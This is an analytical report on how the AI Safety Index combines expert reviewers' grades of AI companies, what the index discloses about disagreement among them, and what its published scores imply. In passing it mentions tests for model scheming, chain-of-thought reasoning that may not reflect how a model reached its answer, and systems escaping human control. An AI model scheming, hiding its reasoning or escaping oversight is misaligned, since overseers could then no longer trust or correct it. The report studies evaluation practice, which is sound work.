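# Disclosure of disagreement among expert reviewers in AI safety ratings

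## How expert grades are combined, and what a report can disclose about disagreement

A scorecard of AI developers is a published set of grades or scores that compares how companies building advanced AI systems handle safety, including how they test models before release, what they commit to in their safety policies, and how they treat employees who raise concerns. Several organisations have produced scorecards, including SaferAI, a non-profit that rates the companies' written safety policies, and a research centre at Stanford that has scored how transparent the companies are about their models. The best-known scorecard to take its grades from a panel of outside experts is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology. FLI says in its summary that it publishes the Index to create "reputational pressure to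 meet higher standards."

Experts who review the same company may give it different grades. When a publisher averages those grades into one letter, readers can learn about the disagreement only from what else the publisher prints.

### The grading procedure of the AI Safety Index

FLI published the first Index in November 2024. The fourth, the Summer 2026 edition, came out in July and covers nine companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, the Chinese developers Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai, and the French company Mistral.

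Staff at the Future of Life Institute (FLI) first collect facts on 37 indicators. An indicator is one practice or outcome, such as whether a company pays outsiders for reporting flaws in its models, or how its model scores on a public safety benchmark. FLI sorts the indicators into six domains: Risk Assessment (6 indicators), Current Harms (9), Safety Frameworks (4), Existential Safety (4), Governance and Accountability (4) and Information Sharing (10). Existential Safety concerns a company's plans for keeping control of future systems that match or exceed human abilities. Most of the evidence is public. FLI adds the answers to a questionnaire, which five of the nine companies returned for this edition.

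On June 3, 2026, the evidence went to seven volunteer reviewers. Some are professors of machine learning, such as Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and others work on governance, such as Robert Trager of Oxford. The form for each domain has a box for each company's letter grade, a box for a short justification, and a space for remarks on the domain as a whole. It also describes what each grade means. In Safety Frameworks, an A means a comprehensive framework with clear thresholds and strong accountability, a C means a basic framework without clear thresholds or detail on governance, and an F means no credible framework.

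A reviewer therefore gives each company one letter grade per domain. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes the reviewers as assigning grades "across 37 indicators in six categories", which could be misread as 37 letters for each company. The indicators are the material that a reviewer reads. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) sets no fixed weights within a domain, so each reviewer decides how much each indicator counts. Reviewers grade only the domains that FLI assigns them based on their expertise.

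The rest is arithmetic. Write $x_{icd}$ for the individual grade, as a number, that reviewer $i$ gives company $c$ in domain $d$, and $n_d$ for the number of reviewers who graded that domain. The company's domain score and overall score are

$$S_{cd} = \frac{1}{n_d}\sum_{i} x_{icd}, \qquad S_c = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{d} S_{cd}.$$

Each of the six domains has equal weight in the overall score, whether it has four indicators or ten. Each grade has a weight of $1/(6n_d)$, where $n_d$ is the number of reviewers who graded the domain, so a reviewer's grade has more effect in a domain that fewer reviewers graded. If all seven reviewers grade a domain, changing one grade by a full letter moves the overall score by 1/42 of a point (about 0.024). If only three grade it, the same change moves the score by 1/18 of a point (about 0.056). FLI's description of the grading does not include the number of reviewers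 per domain, so readers cannot tell which case applies.

To turn letters into numbers FLI uses the scale behind the American grade point average. It prints the top four values and the bottom one. The convention supplies the rest:

| A+ | A | A- | B+ | B | B- | C+ | C | C- | D+ | D | D- | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 4.0 | 3.7 | 3.3 | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0 |

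(The web page of the Future of Life Institute has only the whole letters, from 4.0 for an A to 0 for an F.)

Adjacent grades are 0.3 or 0.4 points apart, except for D- and F, which are 0.7 apart. Two reviewers who disagree over a D- and an F are therefore about twice as far apart numerically as two who disagree over a B and a B-, which matters in an index where failing grades are common.

FLI appears to round down when it converts numerical scores back to letters. Anthropic's 2.66 becomes a C+ although it is closer to a B-, and xAI's 0.65 becomes an F although it is closer to a D-. OpenAI's 2.28 is just below the 2.3 needed for a C+, and the score table accordingly lists a C, but the text of the same report lists a C+. If one reviewer had raised OpenAI's grade by one letter in one domain that all seven graded, that would have been about enough to close the gap.

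### Measuring disagreement within a panel

For a panel of $n$ reviewers with grades $x_1, \dots, x_n$ in one domain, the mean is

$$\bar{x} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i.$$

Spread is how far the individual grades lie from one another. The simplest measure is the range, $x_{\max} - x_{\min}$, which depends on the two most extreme grades and ignores all the others. The interquartile range is the width of the middle half. There are several conventions for computing it in small groups; for seven grades this report takes the distance between the second lowest and the second highest. The standard deviation uses every grade:

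$$s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i - \bar{x})^2}.$$

Dividing by $n$ is right when only the panel itself is of interest. A statistician who treats the seven experts as a sample of all those FLI might have asked would divide by $n-1$ and get a slightly larger figure.

In a hypothetical example, two panels of seven reviewers each grade one company in one domain. In the near-unanimous panel, five reviewers give a C, one a C+ and one a C-. In the two-camp panel, four reviewers give a D, and the other three give a B, a B+ and an A-. Both sets of grades add up to 14.0 points, so both panels publish a mean of 2.0, or a C, even though no reviewer in the two-camp panel gave a C.

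The table includes a variation in which most of the panel roughly agrees and one reviewer gives an F.

| Panel | Individual grades | Mean | Range | Interquartile range | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-unanimous | C+, C, C, C, C, C, C- | 2.0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Two camps | A-, B+, B, D, D, D, D | 2.0 | 2.7 | 2.3 | 1.17 |
| One outlier | B-, B-, C+, C+, C, C, F | 2.0 | 2.7 | 0.7 | 0.86 |

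The panel with two camps and the panel with one outlier both have a range of 2.7, so a reader given only the mean and the range could not tell them apart. The interquartile range separates them well and the standard deviation less well. With only seven letter grades, though, the full list is hardly longer than the statistics and is more informative than any one of those statistics.

An outlier is an individual grade far from the rest of the panel's, like the F in the last row. With seven grades, there is no natural cut-off for "far". The reviewer who gave the F may have made a mistake, or may be the only one who noticed something important. The other six grades average 2.33, so without the F the company would have a C+.

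A minority opinion is a reasoned view that fewer than half the panel hold and that the publisher records as a minority view. A lone F with no comment is an outlier but not a minority opinion, because the reviewer gave no reasons. If the three reviewers who gave the higher grades explain why the company deserves a B or better, and the publisher prints their explanation as the view of three out of seven, that is a minority opinion, even though none of the three is really an outlier. Attribution means linking a grade, vote or comment to a named reviewer. The names of all seven FLI reviewers are public, but a list of names doesn't show who gave which grade.

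### Why reviewers disagree

A wide spread can come from at least three sources, and a reader should respond differently to each.

Reviewers may interpret the same evidence differently. In the governance findings of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), evidence on whistleblowing was mostly missing for some of the weakest companies, including Mistral and DeepSeek, and reviewers disagreed about how to interpret the gap. Some saw "not much to evaluate", while others pointed out that nobody had reported any retaliation at those companies either. The Chinese companies raise another question of interpretation. FLI tells its reviewers that it is not obvious whether companies are more likely to keep their own voluntary promises, which are common in the United States, or to follow draft laws and standards not yet in force, which are common in China. It summarises the Chinese rules and leaves the conclusion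 to the reviewer. Better evidence could settle at least some disagreements of this kind.

Reviewers may also agree on every fact but weight the facts differently. The Current Harms domain includes safety benchmarks as well as lawsuits over deaths and sales to the military. Suppose two reviewers both give a company an A (4.0) on benchmarks and a D (1.0) on its record of real incidents. If one gives the benchmarks 80% of the weight, the company scores $0.8 \times 4.0 + 0.2 \times 1.0 = 3.4$, a B+. If the other gives them a third, it scores 2.0, a C. More evidence would not resolve this disagreement, because the reviewers differ about what matters. FLI deliberately allowed this so that experts could emphasise what they judged most critical, and it acknowledges a tension between that freedom and consistency across the panel. FLI invites reviewers to note on the form how they weighted the indicators,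 but does not require it.

The remaining cause of disagreement is severity. Two reviewers can see the same facts and weigh them alike, yet one grades more harshly. The letter descriptions on the forms are meant to limit this, and FLI ties them to absolute standards so that reviewers do not grade on a curve, but they cannot eliminate it. In Existential Safety, a D means a "weak strategy" and an F means "no credible strategy". One reviewer called Anthropic's plan for reducing the risk "sensible but entirely inadequate." I am not sure which grade went with that remark, and different reviewers could in good faith attach different grades to it.

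Severity does leave a trace that the other causes mostly do not. A rough model of an individual grade within one domain is

$$x_{ic} = q_c + b_i + e_{ic},$$

where $q_c$ is the panel's common view of company $c$, $b_i$ is how lenient or harsh reviewer $i$ is in general, and $e_{ic}$ is whatever is left, including differences in reading and weights. Suppose one reviewer gives three companies a B, a C and a D, and a colleague gives the same three a C, a D and an F. The colleague is one letter harsher throughout, and the two agree completely on the ranking. Had the colleague given a D, a C and a B, the disagreement would be about the companies themselves. The model breaks down near the bottom of the scale, since a harsh reviewer cannot go below an F.

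As long as each reviewer in a domain grades all nine companies, a harsh reviewer lowers every company's score but has little effect on their ranking. Comparisons between domains are less reliable because the reviewers differ from one domain to the next. Existential Safety has the lowest grades in the Index, with no company above a D+. The companies' plans may be that poor, as the reviewers' comments suggest, but the averages alone cannot rule out that stricter reviewers graded that domain.

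### Levels of disclosure

A publisher that holds all the individual grades and comments can choose how much of them to release. Six levels of disclosure cover the relevant practices, and the two-camp panel illustrates what a reader would learn at each level.

1. Average only. The reader sees a C.
2. Average with selected comments. The reader sees a C, with perhaps a sentence of praise and a sentence of criticism that the publisher picked out. Both views evidently existed, but the reader cannot tell how many reviewers held either.
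3. Number of graders and spread. The reader sees a C from seven reviewers with a standard deviation of 1.17, and knows that they disagreed widely, though not in what pattern.
4. Anonymous individual grades. The reader sees all seven letters without names, and the two camps are obvious.
5. Attributed grades. The reader also knows who gave each letter, and can set it against that reviewer's background and other grades.
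6. Written dissent. The reviewers in the minority explain in their own words why they reject the panel grade, and the publisher prints the explanation next to it.

These options are listed roughly in order of increasing disclosure, but a publisher can use a later one without the earlier ones. For example, it can publish unsigned written dissent without any figures on spread. Anonymous grades disclose more if the publisher gives each reviewer a fixed code across all companies, because readers can then check for severity in the way described above. Shuffling the grades for each company prevents this check.

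Summary statistics can reveal individual grades when a panel is small. If only two reviewers grade a domain, the mean and the range are enough to recover both grades. For example, a mean of 2.0 with a range of 2.0 can only come from a B and a D. A publisher that has promised its reviewers confidentiality, as FLI has, would need to check the size of each domain's panel before releasing even the spread.

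## What the AI Safety Index reports say about disagreement among reviewers

FLI has published four editions of the AI Safety Index, each with average grades and comments that FLI selected. The web pages of the first three editions and the full reports of the two summer editions contain no measure of spread, no list of individual grades and no count of the reviewers who graded each domain. The Summer 2026 report contains the only passage in which FLI states outright that reviewers disagreed.

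### The four editions

The table covers the web pages for the 2024 and Winter 2025 editions and the full reports for the two summer editions. The Future of Life Institute's index page shows the Summer 2026 scorecard as the current one.

| | 2024 (web page) | Summer 2025 (full report) | Winter 2025 (web page) | Summer 2026 (full report) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies graded | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Panel size | 7 | 6 | 8 | 7 |
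| Graders per domain | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Individual grades | None, and nothing about confidentiality | Confidential, but FLI reveals one reviewer's top-scoring company in one domain | Confidential | Confidential |
| Spread | None | None | None | None |
| Outliers | None identified | None identified | None identified | None identified |
| Minority opinions | None | None | None | None labelled as such; one passage says that reviewers "diverged" |
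| Unnamed comments | Groups only ("reviewers", "experts", "the review panel") | Single reviewers and groups | Groups only ("reviewers") | Single reviewers and groups |
| Named comments | Bengio, Krueger, Russell | None in the report; Russell on the web page | Maharaj, Russell | None |

The Future of Life Institute now discloses less about its domain grades than it used to. Its Summer 2025 report printed a number beside every domain letter, so a reader could see that Anthropic's C+ in Risk Assessment was a 2.5. The two-page *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) gives only letters for the domains and has numbers only for the overall scores. The domain grades in the Summer 2026 report are also letters only.

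The panel has also changed from edition to edition. Only David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj, Sneha Revanur and Stuart Russell have served on all four panels. For Summer 2025, the Future of Life Institute explained each change: Yoshua Bengio had left for lack of time, Dylan Hadfield-Menell had replaced him, and Atoosa Kasirzadeh had paused her work because of a family emergency. For Summer 2026, the institute thanked Robert Trager for joining and described the panel as "largely unchanged". It didn't mention that Hadfield-Menell and Jessica Newman, who were both on the Winter panel, were no longer on it.

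Nothing suggests that either of the two reviewers who left did so over a disagreement. The turnover matters because FLI prints a trend for each company. OpenAI's overall score went from 2.31 in Winter 2025 to 2.28 in Summer 2026, and FLI marks this as a fall from a C+ to a C. Two departures and one arrival on the panel could easily move an average by 0.03 points without any change at OpenAI. If FLI published anonymous grades with a fixed code for each reviewer, readers could check whether the six who served both times had lowered their grades.

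The appendices cover the material used for grading rather than the reviewers' responses. In the Summer 2026 report, Appendix A contains 85 pages of evidence that FLI sent to the reviewers before they graded, and Appendix B contains the company survey with the companies' full answers. Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI安全指数* (2025), a copy of the Winter 2025 report on a Chinese document site, lists the same two appendices in its table of contents. FLI also attached the indicators and the evidence in 2024. FLI documents this material very thoroughly, but readers of the Summer 2026 report learn about the reviewers' letter grades, justifications and remarks mainly from five pages of domain findings that FLI wrote.

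FLI prints companies' survey answers in full, under the companies' names, but prints only a few phrases from each reviewer's grading form and withholds the reviewer's name.

### What FLI says about confidentiality

In its Summer 2026 report, the Future of Life Institute writes that the final scores are averages of expert assessments, "with individual grades kept confidential". The full Summer 2025 report and the Winter 2025 web page use the same wording.

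The Future of Life Institute (FLI) explains why it withholds individual grades only on the Summer 2025 web page, where it writes that they "remain confidential to ensure candid assessment". FLI does not elaborate, but it may be concerned that a professor might hesitate to give an F to a company that funds colleagues or hires students if the company could see who gave it.

That is a reason to withhold names. It is a weaker reason to withhold anonymous grades, though on a small panel a company might guess who gave which. It seems to be hardly any reason to withhold the number of reviewers who graded each domain, since readers can't infer anyone's opinion from that number alone. FLI does not separately explain why it omits this number.

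In the limitations section of its Summer 2025 report, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) warns that reviewers' backgrounds influence their assessments and that free weighting "may introduce inconsistencies". The Summer 2026 report states, "Panelists' backgrounds inevitably shape their judgments", and also notes the tension between free weighting and consistency. Neither passage gives a figure for the inconsistency, so readers can't tell whether it amounts to a third of a letter grade or two whole letters.

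FLI could supply the figure from grades it already has. For Summer 2026, seven reviewers gave nine companies up to 378 individual grades across six domains. The actual number is lower because not every reviewer graded every domain. FLI published 54 domain grades computed from these individual grades.

In Summer 2025 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) came close to breaking its own rule. In its findings on Risk Assessment, FLI quotes a panellist who had "very low confidence" that companies detect dangerous capabilities in time, and adds that she wrote this "despite assigning Anthropic the highest score among all firms". This tells readers how one reviewer ranked the top company in one domain, and the report's pronoun "her" narrows the candidates from six people to three. I doubt that this harmed anyone, and it makes the quotation much more useful, because it shows that a reviewer could put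 Anthropic first and still think that its testing, like everyone else's, falls well short. FLI leaves this detail out when it reuses the quotation in its key findings and its conclusion.

The same report contains one more disclosure of this kind, in Safety Frameworks. One reviewer explained that they had given extra weight to how companies treat and govern risks because, if nobody has the power to act, "the quality of risk understanding is kind of moot". FLI also notes there that its panel's scores differ from those of SaferAI, which had assessed the same frameworks. It attributes the difference to the panel's weightings but does not explain differences within the panel.

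### Where the reviewers disagreed

The Summer 2026 report discloses disagreement among reviewers in one passage, on Governance and Accountability. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) writes that for the weaker companies, the assessment "turned largely on absence of evidence, and reviewers diverged". As described earlier, one side held that DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral offered little whistleblowing evidence to grade, and the other that nobody had reported any retaliation there. FLI comments that a lack of incidents neither demonstrates robust accountability nor documents a failure.

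This is a real disagreement about how to read silence. A company with no whistleblowing policy and no reported retaliation might treat its staff well, or might have staff who are too frightened to report anything. But the passage leaves out nearly everything a reader would need in order to use it:

- FLI does not say how many reviewers were on each side, so neither view counts as a minority opinion in the sense used here.
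- It does not say whether the reviewers who pointed to the clean record gave higher grades because of it. They may have noted the fact and given an F anyway.
- All three companies have an F in the domain. Whatever the divergence did to the individual grades, it left no visible trace in the published letters.

Other passages in the same report imply disagreement without labelling it. For example, on Existential Safety, FLI writes that the three leading companies had "no explicit safety strategy", but the next sentence quotes one reviewer calling Anthropic's plan "sensible but entirely inadequate". These comments conflict, because the second assumes that a plan exists. By the letter descriptions on the grading form, the first comment points to an F and the second perhaps to a D. Anthropic's panel grade is a D+, which could be an average of several Ds or a mixture of Fs and Cs, and the grade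 alone doesn't show which.

The Safety Frameworks domain contains a smaller possible disagreement. Four companies have published no framework, and FLI writes that they gained some credit for "signing" safety commitments. One reviewer dismissed these commitments as "generic and used only as a reference". If that reviewer gave no credit for the signatures, other reviewers presumably did, since the companies received some. FLI doesn't present this as a disagreement, and it may have been a mild one.

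In the Risk Assessment domain, two reviewers singled out OpenAI for covering the widest range of risks, while one credited Anthropic with strong tests for scheming (a model pursuing hidden aims) and for a model's ability to do AI research on its own. Both companies received a C+. In the key findings, FLI states flatly that OpenAI "now leads" the domain because of its broader set of evaluations. The reviewers' comments are compatible, since one company can test more broadly and another more deeply, but ranking the two depends on how much weight breadth deserves, and the reviewers may well have disagreed about that.

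### Who holds the opinions in the Summer 2026 report

FLI reports no votes, so readers can judge how widely the panel shared an opinion only from the wording around it. The table counts the attributions in the report's domain findings, which give the most detailed account of the comments, and in the executive summary's key findings and the conclusion. Some sentences contain two attributions, so another reader might get slightly different totals.

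| Wording | Domain findings | Key findings | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| "One reviewer", "one panelist" or just "one" | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| "Two reviewers" | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| "Multiple" or "several reviewers" | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| "Some" against "others" | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| "Reviewers" or "panelists" with no number | 18 | 3 | 4 |
| "The panel" or "the review panel" | 0 | 1 | 4 |

Only the domain findings indicate how many reviewers held a view, apart from one comment by a single reviewer in the limitations section. The executive summary does not attribute any opinion to an individual reviewer, and it and the conclusion are the only sections that present "the panel" as having a single view.

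Even in the domain findings, the wording is less informative than it seems. The eleven remarks by "one reviewer" could come from one person or from seven, because FLI does not mark which remarks share an author. "Two reviewers" is hard to interpret without knowing how many people graded the domain. Two would be a majority if three people graded Risk Assessment, but not if seven did. FLI also sometimes attributes a single verbatim quotation to several people. For example, it attributes to "multiple reviewers" the charge that OpenAI and Anthropic are "racing towards recursive self-improvement, risking an irreversible loss of control". (Recursive self-improvement means AI systems building better AI systems.) Each reviewer filled in a separate form, so it's unlikely that several wrote the same ten words. More probably, one reviewer wrote them and FLI found similar points in other forms.

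The selection of comments also introduces a bias. Every reviewer's grade has the same weight in a domain's average, but no such rule applies to comments. A reviewer who writes three pages will therefore supply more quotations than one who writes three lines, even if the second reviewer's grades are further from the mean. FLI introduces one criticism in Existential Safety with the words "one argued at length". It is reasonable to quote a long comment because it contains more to quote, but its length is unrelated to how many other reviewers agreed.

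A year earlier, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) attributed criticisms to individual reviewers. In the key findings for Summer 2025, it reports that "one reviewer" called the lack of planning for human-level AI "deeply disturbing", and that "one reviewer warns" about the quality of safety tests. FLI kept the singular from the domain findings to the last page of that edition, with "as one reviewer noted" and "one expert warned" in the conclusion. Brevity therefore can't fully explain the wording in 2026, since "one reviewer" is hardly longer than "reviewers".

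### Three remarks on their way to the press

Three quotations in the Summer 2026 report show what the change of wording does to particular opinions.

| Remark | In the domain findings | In the key findings | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| "undermined safety frameworks across the board" | One reviewer, about Anthropic | "Reviewers", about four companies | "The panel's assessment" in FLI's conclusion, then "the panel" in Axios |
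| "entirely inadequate" | One reviewer, about Anthropic's plan, with "sensible but" in front | "Panelists", about measures at four companies | "Inadequate", which Axios attributes to the report |
| "detection is not prevention" | One reviewer, about interpretability | Nobody named, about interpretability and chain-of-thought monitoring | A similar point among FLI's recommendations to Anthropic |

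The remark about safety frameworks was originally about Anthropic. The company had promised to pause development on its own if its models approached certain dangers, then replaced that promise with a commitment to consider a pause, depending on what its competitors do. One reviewer judged that this retreat "has undermined safety frameworks across the board". The claim is that a retreat by the company with the most detailed framework weakens the other companies' frameworks too.

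In the key findings, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) applies the same words to the retreats of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta together, and attributes them to "reviewers". This version omits the causal claim about Anthropic's influence and keeps only the weaker, almost circular claim that companies which weaken their frameworks undermine safety frameworks. In the conclusion, FLI drops the quotation marks and writes that "in the panel's assessment" this dynamic has undermined frameworks across the board. Axios then reported that the panel "said they have undermined safety frameworks across the industry".

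FLI's conclusion presented one reviewer's view as the panel's before Axios did the same. FLI quotes reviewers as calling the retreat a "moving goalpost", and Axios changed the quotation to "moving the goalposts". The phrase "moving goalpost" does not appear in the domain findings, so readers cannot tell how many reviewers used it.

More than one reviewer probably supports the broader criticism. In the domain findings, "reviewers" objected that all the developers allow themselves to relax their rules when competitors do not apply similar ones. One reviewer also listed the retreats of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, though this may have been the same person who criticised Anthropic. The specific charge that Anthropic dragged the rest of the industry down with it rests on one identified opinion.

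The phrase "entirely inadequate" changed more. The reviewer's full judgement on Anthropic's plan was "sensible but entirely inadequate", a harsh but mixed verdict. In the key findings, FLI omits "sensible". It lists four "constructive attempts": Anthropic's constitutional classifiers (filters that screen what goes into and comes out of a model), OpenAI's call for governance institutions, Google DeepMind's commitments on monitoring, and Meta's provisions on loss of control. It then writes that panelists judge these to be "entirely inadequate". FLI thus attributes one person's comment to several people, and applies it to particular measures at four companies instead of one company's plan.

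FLI keeps some of the balance by calling the attempts constructive. Axios does too, writing that the report credits the companies' efforts but finds them inadequate to stop a sufficiently capable system from escaping human control. A reader of either Axios or FLI's key findings would take this as the finding of a whole panel.

Loose drafting may explain part of this. According to the same bullet point, no company scored above a C- in Existential Safety, but no company in the table above it scored higher than a D+. The statement is true, but its wording suggests that it was written without checking the table.

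One reviewer's remark that "detection is not prevention" was part of a longer argument that interpretability is inadequate as a company's primary safety strategy. Interpretability is research that tries to work out what a model is doing from its internal computations. The reviewer gave three reasons: finding a problem inside a model does not stop the problem, the method catches most problems but not all, and it draws attention to the model's internals and away from the circumstances in which people use it. The reviewer could still consider interpretability valuable as one tool among several.

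In the key findings, FLI writes that "dominant paradigms such as interpretability" and chain-of-thought monitoring "are questioned because 'detection is not prevention.'" Chain-of-thought monitoring means reading the reasoning that a model writes before it answers, in order to spot bad intentions. The domain findings contain a different objection to it, that the written reasoning is untrustworthy because it may not reflect how the model reached its answer. FLI has merged the two objections into one without attributing the result to anyone. FLI's recommendations to Anthropic also include "Treat prevention as seriously as interpretability/detection", which looks like the same argument.

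In the Summer 2025 report, FLI attributed to "the panel" the criticism that Anthropic relied too much on interpretability, a discipline at an early stage. More research could address that criticism, but not the objection that detection is the wrong kind of thing to rely on. Alignment researchers could reasonably disagree about the second objection, because detecting a dangerous model before release allows a company to withhold it. The panel includes several people who work on alignment, but readers can't see whether any of them disagreed.

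Other reviewers may have agreed with each of these remarks in comments that FLI has not published, so the plural in the key findings may be accurate in all three cases. The phrase "one reviewer judged" attributes the quoted words to one person and does not mean that the rest of the panel disagreed. But the published evidence shows only one reviewer making each remark, and only FLI, whose staff have every form, can check whether others agreed.

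Knowing how many reviewers support a recommendation would matter to the companies too. Max Tegmark, who chairs FLI, told Axios that the institute's survey is "already having an impact in internal discussions". A safety team at Anthropic that wants to act on the recommendation about prevention would have good reason to ask whether it comes from seven experts or from one.

### Named quotations and press coverage

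Some reviewers comment under their own names on the Future of Life Institute's web pages and in its press releases. The institute printed three such comments for the 2024 edition. Krueger called it "horrifying" that companies whose leaders predict that AI could end humanity have no strategy to avert this. Russell said that the companies' safety activity was not yet very effective and that the current technical approach might be a dead end, since it offers no quantitative guarantee of safety. Bengio praised the Index as a way to hold firms to their commitments.

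The Future of Life Institute quotes Russell on its Summer 2025 web page as saying that "none are doing enough". On the Winter 2025 page, it quotes him asking for proof that companies can reduce the annual risk of losing control to one in a hundred million, as for nuclear reactors. Maharaj says on the same page that a description of today's chatbots and the harm they do would have sounded like a "paranoid fever dream" in 2016. The Winter 2025 press release also includes her comment (Future of Life Institute, 2025).

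The expert quotations that FLI published are about the companies or the Index, and none is about a grade. Nobody says that the panel was too generous to Anthropic or too harsh on Meta. FLI chose the quotations for publicity, and all those about the industry are critical of it, so they don't show the range of opinion within the panel. A dissent would state which panel grade the reviewer rejects, what grade the reviewer gave, and why.

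In Winter 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a D in Existential Safety. All three fail Russell's reactor standard by an enormous margin, since he notes that companies admit to risks of one in ten or even one in three. He may have given every company an F, followed the letter descriptions on the form and given a D for a weak strategy, or not graded that domain at all. His public statement does not make clear which he did.

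The press has mostly treated the panel grade as the judgement of a single author. In *It's 'kind of jarring'*, a report on the Winter edition published in Fortune, Kulp (2025) writes that "the org graded eight companies", which presents FLI as the grader. TIME did better in covering the 2024 edition, reporting that a panel of seven independent experts evaluated the companies and naming Bengio and Revanur among them.

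But when a report names reviewers next to an average grade, readers may assume that each reviewer agreed with it. One headline that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) lists for 2024, from the Chinese site Sina, describes the Index as a report in which Bengio participated and gives C as the highest grade. Readers could easily conclude that Bengio thought no company deserved better than a C. He may have thought so, or he may have given a company a B that other reviewers' lower grades brought down in the average. FLI's headline for Summer 2026, "Nobody Gets an A", is similarly ambiguous. It is true of the panel grades, but one or more reviewers may have given Anthropic an A in Information Sharing, where its panel grade is a B+.

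Axios was more sceptical, noting that FLI has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic risks from AI and that the panel includes prominent researchers and advocates who "share significant concerns about advanced AI". If the reviewers start from similar views, their grades may be close together whatever the evidence, and a small spread would be less reassuring than it looks. Publishing the spread would not resolve this problem. Naming who gave each grade might help a little, since readers could see whether the reviewers most worried about catastrophe grade differently from the others.

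Axios also printed a reply from Mistral, which came last. The company argued that FLI's approach penalises developers who release their model weights, the files that let anyone run and modify a model. In Summer 2025, FLI had reported that the panel criticised Meta, Zhipu (now Z.ai) and DeepSeek for releasing their weights, because others can then remove the safeguards, but also acknowledged that people who run a model on their own machines get the highest level of privacy. Both considerations fell within Current Harms, and each reviewer decided how to weigh them. Axios had no way to report whether any reviewer agreed with Mistral in 2026, so the only dissent in its article came from a company with a failing grade.

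## What the published scores imply about the hidden spread

FLI withholds the individual grades, but it prints each company's overall score to two decimal places above six domain letters. Together, the score and the letters are enough to prove that reviewers gave different grades in many domains, including some where FLI mentions no disagreement. None of the calculations below come from FLI. They start from the score table in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) and rest on four assumptions:

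1. Every individual grade is one of the thirteen letters on the usual scale, with 0 for an F, 0.7 for a D- and 4.3 for an A+.
2. FLI averages the exact domain scores and converts them to letters only for display. (If it averaged the letters, Mistral's five Fs and one D- would give 0.12, but its published score is 0.33.)
3. FLI rounds down when it converts a score to a letter.
4. FLI changes nothing after averaging.

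### The rounding rule

All 30 overall scores in the four editions are consistent with FLI rounding down to the next grade value, but many are not consistent with rounding to the nearest grade. The same is true of the domain scores in Risk Assessment, Current Harms and Safety Frameworks that the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index 2024* (2024) printed as numbers. The table shows some of the clearest cases.

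| Score | Edition | Nearest letter | Published letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, overall, 2.66 | Summer 2026 | B- | C+ |
| xAI, overall, 0.65 | Summer 2026 | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud, overall, 0.98 | Winter 2025 | D | D- |
| OpenAI, Current Harms, 1.68 | 2024 | C- | D+ |
| OpenAI, Safety Frameworks, 0.90 | 2024 | D | D- |

The 2024 edition also supports the value of 0.7 for a D-, which FLI leaves out of its printed scale. Meta got an F with 0.65 and xAI got a D- with 0.75, so the boundary lies between those scores.

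FLI published only letter grades for the domains in Summer 2026, but Meta's grades show that it still rounds domain scores down. If FLI rounded to the nearest letter, the scores behind Meta's three D+s, one C-, one D- and one F could total at most 7.55 points, or 1.26 per domain, which is less than Meta's overall score of 1.32.

The one exception is the sentence, mentioned earlier, in which FLI gives OpenAI a C+ for its 2.28. Rounding to the nearest letter grade would explain the C+, but it would also give Anthropic a B- for its 2.66, and the same sentence gives Anthropic a C+. OpenAI's C+ is probably a mistake, perhaps left over from Winter 2025, when OpenAI earned a C+ with a 2.31.

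The fourth assumption is less certain. In 2024 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) lowered the transparency grade by one step for any company that did not engage with its survey. It describes no such penalty for Summer 2026, where survey engagement is one of ten indicators in Information Sharing. If FLI did apply a penalty to that domain, the results in the next part would still hold, because they don't depend on reviewers having disagreed about Information Sharing.

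### Proof that reviewers disagreed

Mistral's overall score of 0.33 corresponds to a total of about 1.98 points across six domains, or at least 1.95 allowing for rounding. Its only grade above an F is a D- in Information Sharing, which means its average there is below 1.0. Its scores in the five F domains must therefore add up to more than 0.95.

Each F domain has an average below 0.7, the value of a D-. One domain alone cannot account for 0.95 points, so at least two of the five have an average above 0 and below 0.7. No letter grade has a value in that range, so the reviewers in those domains cannot all have given the same grade. Some gave Mistral an F and others gave it a higher grade.

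This proof also holds if scores are rounded to the nearest letter instead of down. In that case, the D- could contribute at most 0.85 points and each F at most 0.35, so reviewers would have to have disagreed in at least four of the five domains.

The same argument works for three other companies.

| Company | Total over six domains, at least | Domains above F supply less than | Left for the F domains, more than | F domains | F domains with differing grades, at least |
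|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 1.95 | 1.0 | 0.95 | 5 | 2 |
| DeepSeek | 2.79 | 2.0 | 0.79 | 4 | 2 |
| xAI | 3.87 | 3.6 | 0.27 | 3 | 1 |
| Z.ai | 5.25 | 4.3 | 0.95 | 3 | 2 |

Z.ai is the most informative case. Its three Fs are in Risk Assessment, Existential Safety, and Governance and Accountability, and reviewers gave different grades in at least two of them. The only disagreement the Future of Life Institute (FLI) reports for Z.ai is in governance. So at least one reviewer gave Z.ai a passing grade in Risk Assessment or Existential Safety while another gave it an F, and FLI does not mention this. FLI writes in its text on Risk Assessment that the companies at the bottom "offer little to no substance to assess".

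The argument extends to grades above F. When all reviewers give the same grade, the domain score equals that letter's value, so any excess must come from a domain where grades differed. Meta's six letter grades total 6.3 points, but its overall score implies a total of at least 7.89, which is 1.59 more. Its F could account for up to 0.7 of that excess and each of its three D+s for up to 0.4. The three largest possible contributions add up to less than 1.5, so Meta's reviewers gave differing grades in at least four of the six domains.

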